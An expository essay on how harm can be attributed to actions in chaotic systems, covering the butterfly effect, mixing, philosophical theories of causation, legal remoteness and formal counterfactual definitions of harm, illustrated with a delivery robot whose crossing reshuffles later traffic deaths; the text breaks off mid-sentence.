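# Attributing harm to actions in a chaotic world

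## Can a trivial action change which storms and accidents happen?

People usually attribute a harm to an action by comparing what happened with what would have happened had the agent acted differently. This works well for a driver who hits a cyclist, but badly over long periods in a chaotic system, one like the atmosphere in which tiny differences grow until they determine large events. In such a system, a trivial act can change which storms and accidents happen later without making storms or accidents more frequent. Lawyers, moral philosophers and statisticians all face this problem, as do engineers who build autonomous machines and have to specify in advance which harms a machine must avoid.

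Suppose a delivery robot rolls across a side street and an approaching driver brakes for it. At 50 km/h, a one-second delay leaves the car 14 metres behind where it would have been. The driver meets a red light that she would have passed on green, the cars behind her bunch up differently, and the disturbance spreads through the evening's traffic. Some months later, a lorry kills a pedestrian on the far side of the city. If the robot had waited at the kerb, the lorry would have passed that spot at another moment and the pedestrian would have lived. But a different crash would have killed somebody else.

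Reporting what the robot harmed requires a *baseline*, a course of events to compare the action with. The natural baseline here is that the robot waits. Compared with waiting, the crossing led to one death and prevented another, although nobody could have foreseen either effect and the crossing made neither death more likely. If the designers count such effects as harms and benefits, nearly everything the robot does will count as killing people. To exclude these effects, they need a reason that would not also excuse a robot for knocking down a cyclist.

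The story assumes that a second's delay can determine whether a distant death occurs, and that the delay does not change the odds of such a death. Physicists have studied both claims mainly in the weather.

### Sensitive dependence

A system has *sensitive dependence* if tiny differences in its starting state grow until its later states are wholly different. Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, encountered this in 1961. According to Campbell (2025) in *The butterfly effect is a real phenomenon*, Lorenz reran a weather program after rounding one starting value from .506127 to .506 and got a very different forecast.

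While the gap between two such runs is still small, it grows in proportion to its own size, as money does at compound interest:

d(t) = d(0) · exp(λt)

Here d(0) is the initial gap, d(t) is the gap after time t, and λ is the growth rate, called the Lyapunov exponent, which is positive in a chaotic system. If an error doubles every 1.5 days, λ is 0.693/1.5, or about 0.46 per day. In fifteen days the error doubles ten times, which multiplies it by 1,024, so an error of a thousandth of a degree grows to about one degree.

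The 1.5-day figure is in line with *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), which reports doubling times of 33 to 37 hours in AI weather models. Lorenz (1972), in *Predictability*, the talk behind the phrase "butterfly effect", gave a longer doubling time of about three days for large weather patterns, which implies only 32-fold growth in fifteen days. Early circulation models gave five days. For structures the size of a thunderstorm, the doubling time is only minutes, and *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) concludes that a doubling time means little unless the scale is also given.

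Turned round, the growth law gives an estimate of the *predictability horizon*, the time after which a forecast does no better than long-run frequencies. If Δ is the largest error a forecaster can tolerate, the horizon is

T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/d(0))

With a doubling time of 1.5 days, a starting error of one thousandth of Δ takes fifteen days to grow to Δ, and a starting error of one millionth takes thirty. Instruments a thousand times better would therefore extend the forecast by about two weeks. This estimate is too optimistic for the real atmosphere, because the formula holds only while both errors are vanishingly small (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026, *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*).

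### Lorenz's results of 1963, 1969 and 1972

Lorenz published his first model of chaos in 1963. It consists of three linked equations for a much simplified convecting fluid, and its solutions have the sensitivity just described. In *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024), the physicist Tim Palmer stresses how mild that sensitivity is, because a forecaster using the 1963 model can predict as far ahead as she likes if she makes the starting error small enough.

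In 1969 Lorenz argued that in a fluid with motion on many scales, two almost identical states come to differ as much as two randomly chosen ones within a finite time "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". Palmer illustrates this with a weather model that divides the air into boxes 10 km wide and forecasts well for 7 days. Halving their width removes the errors that came from ignoring everything between 5 and 10 km. But errors at the smaller scale grow faster, in his example twice as fast, so the first halving adds only 3.5 days, the next adds 1.75, and so on. The total is 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 14 days, however small the boxes become. Valadão and colleagues retell an older version of the argument in terms of eddies. An error takes about one turnover of an eddy to spread to the next larger size, and small eddies turn over so quickly that the total time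 is finite even with infinitely many sizes. If each size is double the one below, the total is about 2.7 turnovers of the largest eddy.

Researchers still dispute whether the limit of weather prediction is about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports starting conditions from which forecasts stay accurate for more than a month. However, it relies on a kind of model that does not reproduce the fast growth of very small errors, as Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. A limit of five weeks instead of two would hardly matter in the case of the pedestrian, who dies months after the robot's crossing.

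The title of Lorenz's 1972 talk asks whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil sets off a tornado in Texas. Lorenz left the question unanswered, but he remarked that if a flap can help to generate a tornado, it can equally well prevent one. He added that over the years such tiny disturbances don't change how often tornadoes occur, but at most the sequence in which they occur. He also pointed out that no experiment on the atmosphere itself could settle the question, since whoever disturbs it will never learn what it would have done undisturbed. Similarly, even if the robot's crossing did determine who died, nobody could afterwards identify the people who died because of it.

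### Whether a butterfly is large enough

In 2024 two groups argued over the title question in the magazine *Physics Today*. In *Butterfly effects*, a reply to Palmer's article, Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024) objected that sensitive dependence in a set of equations differs from the effect of a real insect. At very small scales viscosity, the internal friction of the air, turns motion into heat faster than the surrounding flow can replace it. In *Can a Butterfly in Brazil Really Cause a Tornado in Texas?*, Pielke puts these scales at 0.1 to 10 millimetres. A flap stirs the air on a scale close to 10 millimetres, so its energy should turn to heat almost at once. He grants that a thunderstorm in Brazil can affect the weather far away, and that nobody yet knows how large a disturbance has to be to escape the damping.

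Palmer (2024), in a reply also headed *Butterfly effects*, called this plausible but heuristic, because nobody has rigorously proved or disproved the effect. He added that even single molecules might matter, citing *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* by Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024). They simulated a "shell model", which represents turbulence as a series of eddy sizes with one velocity each, and disturbed it only with the random motion of molecules. The randomness spread from the smallest eddies to the largest. Their formula implies that in air near the ground, this randomness takes over an eddy one metre across in about ten seconds and an eddy one kilometre across in about 17 minutes. They acknowledge that whether real fluids behave this way is an open question.

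Valadão and colleagues tested the literal butterfly in a model of the same type by disturbing only the scales at which viscosity dominates. The disturbance first shrank, in some runs by several orders of magnitude, and later grew exponentially. The damping Pielke describes therefore occurs in the model, but it is temporary. They add, however, that the disturbance may shrink until nobody could tell it from thermal noise. Whether it could still affect the weather then depends on whether molecular motion can steer large eddies, the question Bandak and colleagues address. If it can, a flap that ends as heat could still matter because it has rearranged the molecules. Otherwise, the butterfly probably has no effect. The question remains unsettled. Campbell reports that in 2025 Pielke still answered the title question with a "categorical NO", while his co-author Shen called the effect a metaphor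 that nobody had proved or disproved.

The problem about harm arises even if a butterfly's flap is too small to affect the weather. Lorenz counted "our own species" among the more powerful creatures whose movements would matter if a flap did. A robot half a metre wide disturbs the air on a scale fifty times that of the flap. It also delays the car, and a car running 14 metres behind its former schedule drags a wake metres across through different air at every point of its journey. Pielke's argument does not exclude disturbances of this size, but it does not show that they grow either. Even if only a disturbance the size of a thunderstorm could change later weather, a trivial action could still affect what happens by a route that does not involve the weather.

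### Traffic and the timing of conceptions

MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) take that second route, through human reproduction, in *The Paralysis Argument*. About 200 million sperm compete to fertilise an egg, and a difference of a few milliseconds is likely to change which one succeeds. An act that slightly delays a future parent on the day of conception therefore leads to the birth of a different child. Road traffic spreads small delays over many people, some of whom will conceive a child that day.

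MacAskill and Mogensen also estimate that, if people have on average one child each, an action that alters in any way the course of 700,000 days of people's lives has probably altered a conception. The figure looks cautious. A life of 80 years contains about 29,000 days, so 700,000 days make up some 24 lifetimes, which would include about 24 conceptions. The estimate therefore allows for many delays that fade before evening. MacAskill and Mogensen accept that a single drive to the supermarket may well affect fewer than 700,000 people on the day itself. But changes to one day slightly change the next, and if the drive alters the rest of even one person's life, it will on average have shifted the timing of one conception.

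After that the effects multiply. The new person drives, delays others and has children, and so does everyone whose birth those delays bring about. A motorist is involved in three or four road accidents in a lifetime, and three accidents in a thousand are fatal, according to American figures that MacAskill and Mogensen cite. Roughly one motorist in a hundred is therefore involved in a fatal crash. The robot adds this risk for every driver it causes to exist and removes it for every driver it prevents from existing. MacAskill and Mogensen suggest that, over enough generations, one act may cause and avert thousands or even millions of fatal accidents.

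In a footnote, they call chaos theory a "red herring" in this debate. They argue that sensitive dependence also occurs in systems that are not chaotic, and that chaotic systems combine small-scale disorder with large-scale order, so small disturbances can affect them less than they affect some linear systems. The first point is fair. Which sperm fertilizes an egg can depend on milliseconds without any exponential growth, and so can whether a car gets through a traffic light before it changes. The second point supports the puzzle as much as it weakens it. Lorenz described this large-scale order when he said that the frequency of tornadoes stays the same, and a theory of harm that looks at individual victims has difficulty because the victims change while the frequency does not.

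### Mixing

Chaos produces this order through *mixing*, the tendency of different starting distributions to spread out until every coarse measurement gives them the same probabilities. Park, in *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, explains it with a picture that goes back to the physicist Willard Gibbs. A drop of ink falls into a glass of water. Stirring draws it out into ever finer threads, and in the end every spoonful of water holds the same share of ink, wherever the drop fell. In the picture the glass stands for all possible states of the weather, and the drop for all the states that fit a rough description of today. For any two roughly described events, A now and B at a later time t,

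P(B at time t | A now) → P(B) as t grows

so that in the long run A carries no information about B. Park applies this to the butterfly by holding the rest of the world exactly fixed and varying only the fine details of the flap, or of the butterfly's sitting still. The many slightly different flaps lead to a tornado in the same proportion of cases as the many slightly different ways of not flapping. To change almost anything in the distant past, he writes, is in effect to re-roll the dice for the present. Whether the flap then counts as a cause of the tornado is a further question, on which theories of causation disagree.

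A toy model shows both how single histories diverge and how probabilities converge. The state of the weather is one number x between 0 and 1. Every 1.5 days x doubles, and only the part after the decimal point remains. A storm occurs whenever x lies between 0.40 and 0.43, which happens 3 per cent of the time in the long run. The robot's choice shifts the starting value of x by 0.0125, and the observer knows x only to within about 0.001.

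| | Robot crosses | Robot waits |
|---|---|---|
| Range of x at the start | 0.5000 to 0.5010 | 0.5125 to 0.5135 |
| Chance of a storm on day 7.5 | 0% | 94% |
| Chance of a storm on day 15 | 3% | 3% |
| One exact history, day 15 | 0.5004 has become 0.410: storm | 0.5129 has become 0.210: no storm |
| Another exact history, day 15 | 0.5006 has become 0.614: no storm | 0.5131 has become 0.414: storm |

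After five doublings each range is still only about 0.03 wide. By chance, one lies almost wholly inside the storm band and the other wholly outside it, so for a week the crossing greatly changes the odds of a storm. After ten doublings each range covers the whole interval from 0 to 1 evenly, so both give the same odds. Even so, the crossing brought on a storm that would not otherwise have happened in the first exact history and prevented one in the second.

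Forecasters don't know the exact state either, so they run an *ensemble*, a set of simulations started from slightly different states, typically 50 according to Palmer. If 10 of the 50 runs produce rain on Thursday, the forecast is a 20 per cent chance of rain. In principle, one could run one ensemble in which the robot crosses and another in which it waits. Beyond the horizon, the share of runs with a storm should be the same in both, apart from sampling error, even though the storms occur in different runs.

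This result is less certain for the real world than the toy model suggests. The probabilities become exactly equal only in the limit of infinite time, though Park argues that the difference becomes negligible much sooner. It is notoriously hard to prove that even a simplified system is chaotic. The atmosphere also takes in energy from the sun and loses it through friction, so its states spread over a restricted set, the "strange attractor", instead of over every conceivable state. Simulations by Bandak and colleagues give some support for convergence within a finite time. Single runs became unpredictable, while the statistics of the eddies settled to the same distribution for both kinds of molecular noise they tried. Nobody has comparable evidence for traffic and family life. For these, MacAskill and Mogensen rely on the weaker claim that a person choosing between driving and staying at home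 has no more reason to expect a given remote death from one than from the other.

### Effects that do not wash out

Mixing removes the influence of where a system started, but not the effect of a change in the system itself. In Gibbs's picture, the final spread of the ink depends on the shape of the glass, not on where the drop fell. A lasting rise in greenhouse gases is like a change in the shape of the glass, because it changes how much heat the atmosphere retains. Two worlds with different amounts of carbon dioxide therefore mix towards different long-run distributions of weather. Nobody can say which heatwave would have been missing from the cooler world, but heatwaves are more probable in the warmer one, and they remain so as long as the extra gas stays in the air.

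A broken dam harms people in two ways that mixing does not erase. The first flood reaches the valley within hours, long before the predictability horizon, and would appear in nearly every run of an ensemble of simulations. After that, each heavy rain is more likely to cause a flood until someone rebuilds the dam. A robot that crashes into a traffic light and disables it for a month has a similar effect on a smaller scale. Collisions at the junction become more likely that month, though which cars collide still depends on chance.

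The horizon also differs between quantities. Lorenz said in 1972 that weekly average temperature and total rainfall may be predictable further ahead than a given day's weather pattern. An action can therefore still affect the odds of a wet month when it no longer affects the odds of rain on a particular afternoon.

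## If the storm would not have happened otherwise, did the action cause it?

Philosophers who ask whether one event caused another usually look for some kind of dependence. An event shows *counterfactual dependence* on an action if it would not have happened, or very probably would not have, without the action. It shows *probabilistic dependence* if the action changes its probability. Usually the two go together. When a driver hits a cyclist and breaks her leg, the collision makes a broken leg more likely, and the leg would not have broken without it. A sunrise shows only probabilistic dependence on a rooster's crow, since hearing the crow gives people reason to expect the sun but silencing the rooster would not delay it. Park argues that chaotic systems produce the opposite case, in which an event would not have happened without the action, but the action did not change its probability.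 The pedestrian's death, months after the robot's crossing, appears to be such an event.

### Equal odds, different outcomes

Park's argument starts from mixing, which makes a tornado at a particular place and time a month later about equally probable whether or not the butterfly flaps. Such a tornado is very unlikely in either case, so the probability that it does not occur without the flap is close to one. In ordinary speech, a high probability is enough to support a statement about what would have happened. People say that an ice cube left on the counter would have melted, although physics allows a minute chance that it would have become colder. By the same standard, if a butterfly flapped and a tornado followed a month later, the tornado would not have occurred without the flap. It is a *redrawn outcome*, one whose occurrence may depend on an action that does not change its probability.

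The dependence comes entirely from the event's rarity. Sunshine over a patch of the Mojave desert is so probable that it would almost certainly have occurred without the flap. Whether an event depends on an action is therefore very sensitive to how narrowly one describes the event. This pedestrian's death under a lorry on this corner depends on the robot's crossing, but the fact that somebody died in the city's traffic that year does not.

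Park also admits that he treats the two cases differently. He takes the actual course of events as given and judges only the alternative by its odds. If he judged both by their odds, he would have to concede that even with the flap, the tornado very probably would not have occurred. He argues that when we ask what would have happened under conditions that did occur, we already know the answer. Most philosophers of language accept this convention, though some dispute it.

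A tornado can also be equally likely with or without an action because it doesn't depend on the action. If John sneezes in London just before a tornado touches down in Texas, the tornado would have struck however he sneezed, and even if he hadn't, so its probability is 100 per cent either way. In the butterfly's case, only a few of the exact ways of flapping or of sitting still lead to a tornado. Park pictures these as sprinkles scattered so finely through a cookie that the slightest change in the wingbeat moves from a sprinkle to the dough, where no tornado follows. Equal odds alone therefore don't show whether the tornado depended on the action.

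### How theories of causation divide

Philosophers who analyse causation through probability require, roughly, that

P(B | A and K) > P(B | not-A and K)

where A is the cause, B the effect and K the relevant background. On such a theory the flap does not cause the tornado, because the two sides are equal. A defender of the butterfly might describe the flap in its exact physical detail. Given that precise movement and the precise state of everything else, the tornado was certain, while without a flap it was very improbable. Park objects to comparing a precisely described event with a loosely described alternative, because the method gives absurd results elsewhere. It implies that a motorcyclist who arrives safely made his safe arrival more likely by not taking the less dangerous bus, and that a smoker who happens to stay healthy owes his health to smoking.

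The flap has a stronger claim to be a cause under counterfactual theories. David Lewis, the philosopher who did most to develop them, proposed in 1973 that one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. In his version, the tornado must be absent from all the possible worlds that are most like ours except that the butterfly sits still. A few of those worlds contain the tornado anyway, so the flap fails the test, but so does nearly everything that people ordinarily call a cause. The flap passes a weaker test that requires only that the tornado would very probably not have happened without it.

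In 2000 Lewis based a revised theory of causation on "influence". One event influences another if changes in how or when the first happens would change how, when or whether the second happens. He compared this to wiggling one part of a machine to see which other parts move. In the atmosphere, changing practically any event changes practically all the weather a month later, so on this theory practically every weather event is causally connected with practically every one that follows much later.

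Chains of causes are also a problem for probability theories. Given a detailed enough description of the air around the butterfly, the state of the air a moment later is almost certain, and so on until the tornado. Each step makes the next one more probable. If a chain of such steps amounts to causation, the flap is a cause after all, even though it does not raise the probability of the tornado. Park answers that the chain is not stable. If the same weather occurred again, as far as anyone could describe it, unnoticed differences would soon lead to a different outcome. Meteorologists can explain a tornado by warm air and dense cloud, and explain these by earlier weather, but every step back requires a finer description, until the details are too small to count as weather. A definition of harm that traces responsibility link by link therefore also needs a test of whether the original action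 made the final harm more likely.

Park concludes that there is no correct answer to whether the flap caused the tornado. People use the concept of a cause mainly to control events, and they can only make a difference on purpose when the effect is predictable. So nobody had to decide whether predictability is part of what "cause" means or merely accompanies causes in everyday life. In a chaotic system, an action can make a difference that nobody could predict, so the two meanings give different answers, and the existing concept of a cause does not settle which one applies.

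An online discussion headed *Does butterfly affect?* uses both meanings of "cause". Its author, who works on complex systems, argued that a butterfly cannot cause a hurricane because its effect on the range of possible outcomes is no larger than the background noise. A commenter replied that the right comparison removes the butterfly and holds everything else fixed, as in the framework of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and that by this test a small disturbance can cause a large change. The commenter compared chaos to adding up a long list of numbers and asking whether the total is odd. Changing any one number from odd to even reverses the answer, so the answer depends equally on every number.

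Such disagreement does not prove Park right, since one side may be mistaken. A roulette wheel provides a better test, without the month's delay. The croupier pauses for a second before spinning, and the ball lands on 17, one of 37 numbers. A player who had bet on 17 can say that without the pause she would almost certainly have lost. A casino investigating whether the croupier caused her win will ignore the pause, because it favoured no number. Both are using ordinary English, which supports Park's view. The meaning of "cause" is therefore not enough to settle whether the robot harmed the pedestrian. Whoever defines harm has to choose between the two meanings and defend the choice on other grounds.

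### Whether there is a fact about the unchosen act

The counterfactual test requires a truth about what would have happened if the robot had waited. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, denies that there is one for distant consequences. He mainly argues against objective consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Only acts that somebody performs have actual consequences, so this view has to compare them with the consequences the other acts would have had.

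Suppose you help an old lady across the street instead of going to the pub. If the world contains real chance, Hájek argues, there is no fact about how the next coin toss would have turned out had you gone to the pub, because it might have landed either way. The same applies to which child somebody would have conceived that night, and to everything the child's descendants would have done.

Even if the laws of nature are deterministic, they don't settle what would have happened if someone had gone to the pub. "Going to the pub" covers arriving 17 milliseconds after a given second and arriving 18 milliseconds after it, and the two may lead to very different histories over the next century. Nobody can choose to arrive at one millisecond rather than the next, so comparing exact arrival times doesn't solve the problem. Hájek calls this problem clumsiness, and it would remain even if God told you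 which millisecond was best. An exact arrival time also specifies only a tiny part of the world, while what follows under deterministic laws depends on the state of the whole world.

A definition of harm based on whether a person would have been better off needs exactly the kind of fact that Hájek denies. The robot could have waited in countless ways, such as a centimetre closer to the kerb or a few milliseconds longer. The pedestrian lives in most of these cases but dies in a few. The crossing therefore harmed her if the definition requires only a high probability that she would have lived, but not if it requires her to live in every case. The crossing did not save any particular person by either standard. Somebody else would have died if the robot had waited, but who depends on exactly how it waited, and the chance is small for each candidate. On the lenient standard, the robot's record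 would therefore include deaths but no rescues.

The case is much clearer if the robot knocks down a cyclist. In practically every way the robot could have waited, she would have ridden on unhurt. Hájek accepts that claims about near and loosely described consequences are common sense, but he believes most of them are strictly false too, since something else might always have gone wrong.

Hájek criticises the philosopher Hilary Greaves's formulation of consequentialism and considers a reply on her behalf. The reply is that to imagine an unchosen act, we change the act and keep whatever it does not affect. For example, someone who declined to bet on heads can say, once the coin has landed heads, that she would have won. Hájek objects that any action disturbs the electromagnetic field around it, and that the disturbance spreads at the speed of light, so hardly anything nearby is strictly unaffected.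 Other philosophers hold that for every unchosen act there is a basic fact about the entire history that would have followed. Hájek finds it hard to believe that there are endlessly many such facts.

The best reply considers many alternative histories instead of looking for a single one. One can fix the surroundings, as Park does, consider all the ways the robot might have waited, and ask in what proportion of them the pedestrian dies. Hájek's own remedy is similar. He replaces what would have happened with the chance of each outcome given each act. How a coin lands may depend on the finest details of the toss, but the chance of heads is one half no matter who tosses it or how high. Chances also capture dangers that the counterfactual test misses. If a psychopath wires a doomsday device to a fair coin, billions of people might die, but it is not true that they would. The act is terrible because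 the probability of their deaths is one half.

This reply assumes that the relevant chances exist and that we can compare them. Hájek thinks we often need to know only which of two acts has the better prospects, not the numbers, though he grants that many cases are hard. Defining harm by chances also limits what we can conclude about individuals. If an act raises everyone's risk of an illness, the probabilities show how much worse the act made people's prospects, but not who fell ill because of it.

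### Sensitive and insensitive causes

One can also count the flap as a cause and still treat it differently from a gunshot. Lewis described writing a strong letter of recommendation that got somebody a job. The runner-up then took a job elsewhere, other people changed jobs in turn, and all of them met and married people they would not otherwise have met. Some of their descendants would never have existed without the letter, and those descendants will eventually die. By the counterfactual test, the letter caused their deaths. Lewis called this causation sensitive, because a small change in circumstances would have broken the connection. A shot fired at point-blank range causes death insensitively, because only something remarkable could prevent the death. Lewis suggested that killing means causing death insensitively, so on this view he did not kill anyone by writing the letter.

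Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, reports that every audience laughed at the idea that the letter caused a death. He explains this by separating two statements. If Lewis does not write the letter, the descendant does not die, and this holds in almost any circumstances because she never exists. If Lewis does write it, she dies only if a long series of accidents also occurs. For example, she would not have been born if her great-grandfather had spent a little less time in the bar where he met her great-grandmother. Woodward thinks a causal claim seems odd mainly because the second statement, which leads from the cause to the effect, is fragile. The robot's crossing and the pedestrian's death follow the same pattern. If the robot had waited, the pedestrian would have lived under nearly any variation in the traffic, but given that it crossed, her death still depended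 on thousands of other journeys going exactly as they did.

The number of steps does not determine how sensitive a causal link is. A shot through the heart kills by stopping the circulation and starving the brain of oxygen, but listing these steps does not make the effect less reliable. Woodward contrasts this with a case in which Billy has promised to throw a rock at a bottle if Suzy scratches her nose. She does, and the bottle breaks. That chain is short, but it would not exist without Billy's promise. Which changes in circumstances to consider is partly a matter of judgement. Most people would ignore the possibility of a steel wall between the rock and the bottle, but not that of a gust of wind. Once they agree on a list of changes, whether the link survives them is a question of fact.

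Woodward suggests that sensitivity matters to people because reliable causes give them control. For example, a murderer who does not know his victim's diet or health would do well to choose a poison that works in most circumstances over one that works only in special ones.

Sensitivity, however, excludes too much as a test of harm. Suppose that a factory's fumes give one neighbour in ten thousand a fatal cancer. Each death may depend on small details of breathing, diet and cell chemistry, so its link to the fumes can be about as sensitive as the link between the letter and a descendant's death. But unlike the robot's crossing, the fumes add deaths, and this difference appears only when one compares probabilities.

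### Experiments on robust links

Psychologists have tested whether people judge robust, or insensitive, causal links differently from sensitive ones. In *Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation*, Grinfeld, Lagnado and colleagues (2020) showed 102 people 20 short animations of a game. A player threw a dart, and the ring it hit determined how many dice a computer then rolled. A total of six or more won a point.

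| Where the dart landed | Dice rolled | Winning rolls | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two outer rings | 1 | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| Two middle rings | 2 | 26 of 36 | 72% |
| Two inner rings | 3 | 206 of 216 | 95% |

After each clip, 52 participants rated how responsible the player was for the result, and the other 50 rated how much the player had caused it. Some clips showed wins with a total of exactly six from one, two or three dice, so the researchers could compare identical results reached more or less robustly. People held the player more responsible when more of the possible rolls would have won. Grinfeld and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which Alex won if a coin landed heads and two dice totaled more than a set number. People were more willing to hold the coin flip responsible for the win when the dice had to exceed 2, which happens in 35 of 36 rolls, than when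 they had to exceed 11, which happens in only one.

In both games the more robust link also gave better odds. Grinfeld and colleagues use an example of two drugs to separate robustness from probability. Without treatment, 20 per cent of patients recover. With the first drug, 60 per cent recover, whichever of two equally common conditions they have. The second drug cures everyone with one condition but does nothing for patients with the other, whose recovery rate stays at 20 per cent. The average recovery rate is 60 per cent with either drug, but the first is more robust.

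In experiments that kept the probability equal in this way, judgements of responsibility still rose with robustness. In the last experiment, robustness raised judgements of responsibility but not judgements of how strongly the action had caused the result. People therefore seem to judge responsibility by something other than the strength of a cause, which makes their disagreement about butterflies less surprising. However, the players wanted to win, and a better throw improved their chances, so these results don't show how people would judge an unintended death that an action made no more likely.

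### Coincidence and foreseeability in law

Courts faced this problem long before anyone wrote about chaos. A person who sues for an injury normally has to show that it would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. This is the test of counterfactual dependence. Far too many actions pass it, so judges limit it. In English negligence law, a defendant pays only for kinds of damage that a reasonable person could have foreseen, and lawyers call other damage too remote. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that courts, like ordinary people, also refuse to trace causation through a coincidence. If a man knocks somebody down and a tree happens to fall at that moment and kill the victim, the attacker caused the bruises but not the death.

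In 1899 the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania decided a case of this kind, Berry v. Sugar Notch Borough. Berry was driving a tram through the town in a storm, faster than the local speed limit allowed, when the wind blew a tree down onto it. He sued the borough for having left a dangerous tree standing. The borough replied that at a lawful speed he would not have been under the tree when it fell. The court ruled for Berry. It agreed that his speed had brought him to that spot at that moment, but considered this pure chance, since a slow tram might just as easily have been hit and a fast one might have got past in time.

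If Berry had run somebody over, his speed would have counted against him, because speeding makes collisions more likely, but it does not make trees more likely to fall on trams. The court also mentioned foresight, but foresight alone would not settle the robot's case. Anyone who has followed MacAskill and Mogensen's argument can foresee that a crossing will, over the years, lead to fatal accidents that waiting would have avoided, and fatal accidents are a familiar kind of harm. If responsibility depends only on whether somebody could have foreseen that kind of harm, the robot is responsible for those accidents. By the reasoning in Berry's case it is not, because waiting would have been just as likely to end in a death.

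## How much harm is counted when the victims change but the odds do not?

A court can set aside coincidences case by case, but the designers of a delivery robot have to define harm in advance. Many attempts start from the *counterfactual comparative account*, the view that an act harms someone if and only if that person would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, call this the most widely accepted definition of harm and express it as a formula that software can evaluate.

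### Two formal definitions of harm

Richens and colleagues imagine two drugs for a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. A safe drug cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 per cent survive. A risky drug cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. The survival rates are equal, but doctors prefer the safe drug because the risky one kills some patients who would have recovered untreated.

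The formula compares how well off a person is after an action with how well off the same person would have been after a default action, which here means no treatment. If U(1) and U(0) stand for these two levels of welfare,

expected harm = E[max(0, U(0) − U(1))]

expected benefit = E[max(0, U(1) − U(0))]

where E is the average over everything the agent does not know. Benefit minus harm equals the change in average welfare. If the only outcomes are survival and death, the expected harm is the probability that the patient dies after treatment but would have lived without it. For the safe drug this is zero. For the risky drug it is 10 per cent, since half of the 20 per cent whom it kills would have survived the disease.

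An agent that maximises average welfare is indifferent between the drugs. Richens and colleagues therefore subtract λ times the harm from welfare. With λ = 1, a harm counts twice as much as an equal benefit. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, they found that a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90 per cent but the drug's effect by only 2 per cent. They also prove that, under mild conditions, any agent whose goal depends only on actions and results will do needless harm if its environment changes in certain ways. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies the same account to AI systems and shows how an observer could estimate, within limits, how much harm a system expects its decisions to cause.

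If waiting is the robot's default action, the formula treats the pedestrian like the cyclist, because she died after the crossing and would almost certainly have lived without it, assuming there is a fact about what would have happened. The formula also credits the crossing with saving somebody else, but the penalty for her death outweighs that credit whenever λ is above zero.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) rejects the counterfactual comparative account for other reasons. In an example it takes from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack, yet the heart attack clearly harmed him. The paper therefore uses a broader test, "actual causation", in which we can hold some facts fixed while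 changing the supposed cause. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill Batman and remove the heart attack, he lives.

They also want to separate harming from failing to benefit. If Batman considers giving Robin golf clubs but keeps them, Robin would have been better off with the gift, but Batman did not harm him. They therefore use a default level of welfare, roughly what a person could reasonably expect. On their definition, an action harms someone if that person ends up below the default and the action, compared with some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one. For "strict harm", the alternative must also not have led to a worse outcome. If a self-driving car steers into a fence and slightly injures its passenger, when it would otherwise have hit a stationary car much harder, it harms him but does not strictly harm him.

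Neither change excludes the pedestrian's death. Her default is presumably to be alive. Actual causation includes every action that passes the plain counterfactual test, along with some that fail it. The harm is even strict, because she would have lived if the robot had waited. Lowering the default until death no longer falls below it would exclude her death, but it would also exclude the cyclist's. Beckers and colleagues allow the default to vary with the context, but this would require another criterion for which deaths get the lower default. They also expect people to apply the definition to models with few variables. A small model of the street corner would leave the pedestrian out, but only because the modeller had already decided that she did not matter.

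The definition of harm from Beckers and colleagues widens the problem. For Richens and colleagues, the default action never harms anyone, so a robot that waits by default harms no one. Beckers and colleagues object that a doctor who follows the guidelines and sets off a rare allergic reaction has still harmed the patient. They therefore allow an action to be compared with any alternative, so a robot that waits harms anyone who dies but would have lived if it had crossed.

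### What the two rates reveal

To see how many such harms there are, let p1 be the probability that a person suffers a given harm if the agent acts, and p0 the probability under the baseline. The difference p1 − p0 is the *excess risk*. Everyone falls into one of four groups:

| | Harm under the baseline | No harm under the baseline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if the agent acts | B (both) | H (harmed by the act) | p1 |
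| No harm if the agent acts | S (spared by the act) | N (neither) | 1 − p1 |
| Total | p0 | 1 − p0 | 1 |

The top row gives H = p1 − B, and the left column gives S = p0 − B. Subtracting one from the other gives

H − S = p1 − p0

whatever B is. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, credit this result to the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins, who published it in 1986. The excess risk is therefore the share of people whom the act harms minus the share whom it spares, and a small difference can hide two large numbers.

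Since S cannot be negative, H is at least p1 − p0. H also cannot exceed the total of its row or its column. Hence

max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ H ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0)

More data of the same kind will not narrow this range. A randomised trial measures p1 in one group of people and p0 in another, so it does not show how the same person would fare both with and without treatment (*Path-specific harm decomposition*, 2026). Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that the rates determine H only if, in each group of people who look alike in the data, at least one of the two options gives everyone the same outcome. Simulations have the same problem, because two models of a patient can make identical predictions but imply different probabilities of harm (*Same Predictions, Different Harms*, 2026). The upper bound is the most harm that the predictions allow, and it is not evidence that this much harm occurs.

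Anyone who wants a single number has to add an assumption. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) reviews several. One is monotonicity, which here means that the act never spares anyone, so that H equals the excess risk. This is plausible for a poison but not for a disturbance that rearranges a city's traffic. Another is independence, which means that knowing whether a person suffers the harm in one case gives no information about the other. Then B = p1 · p0, and

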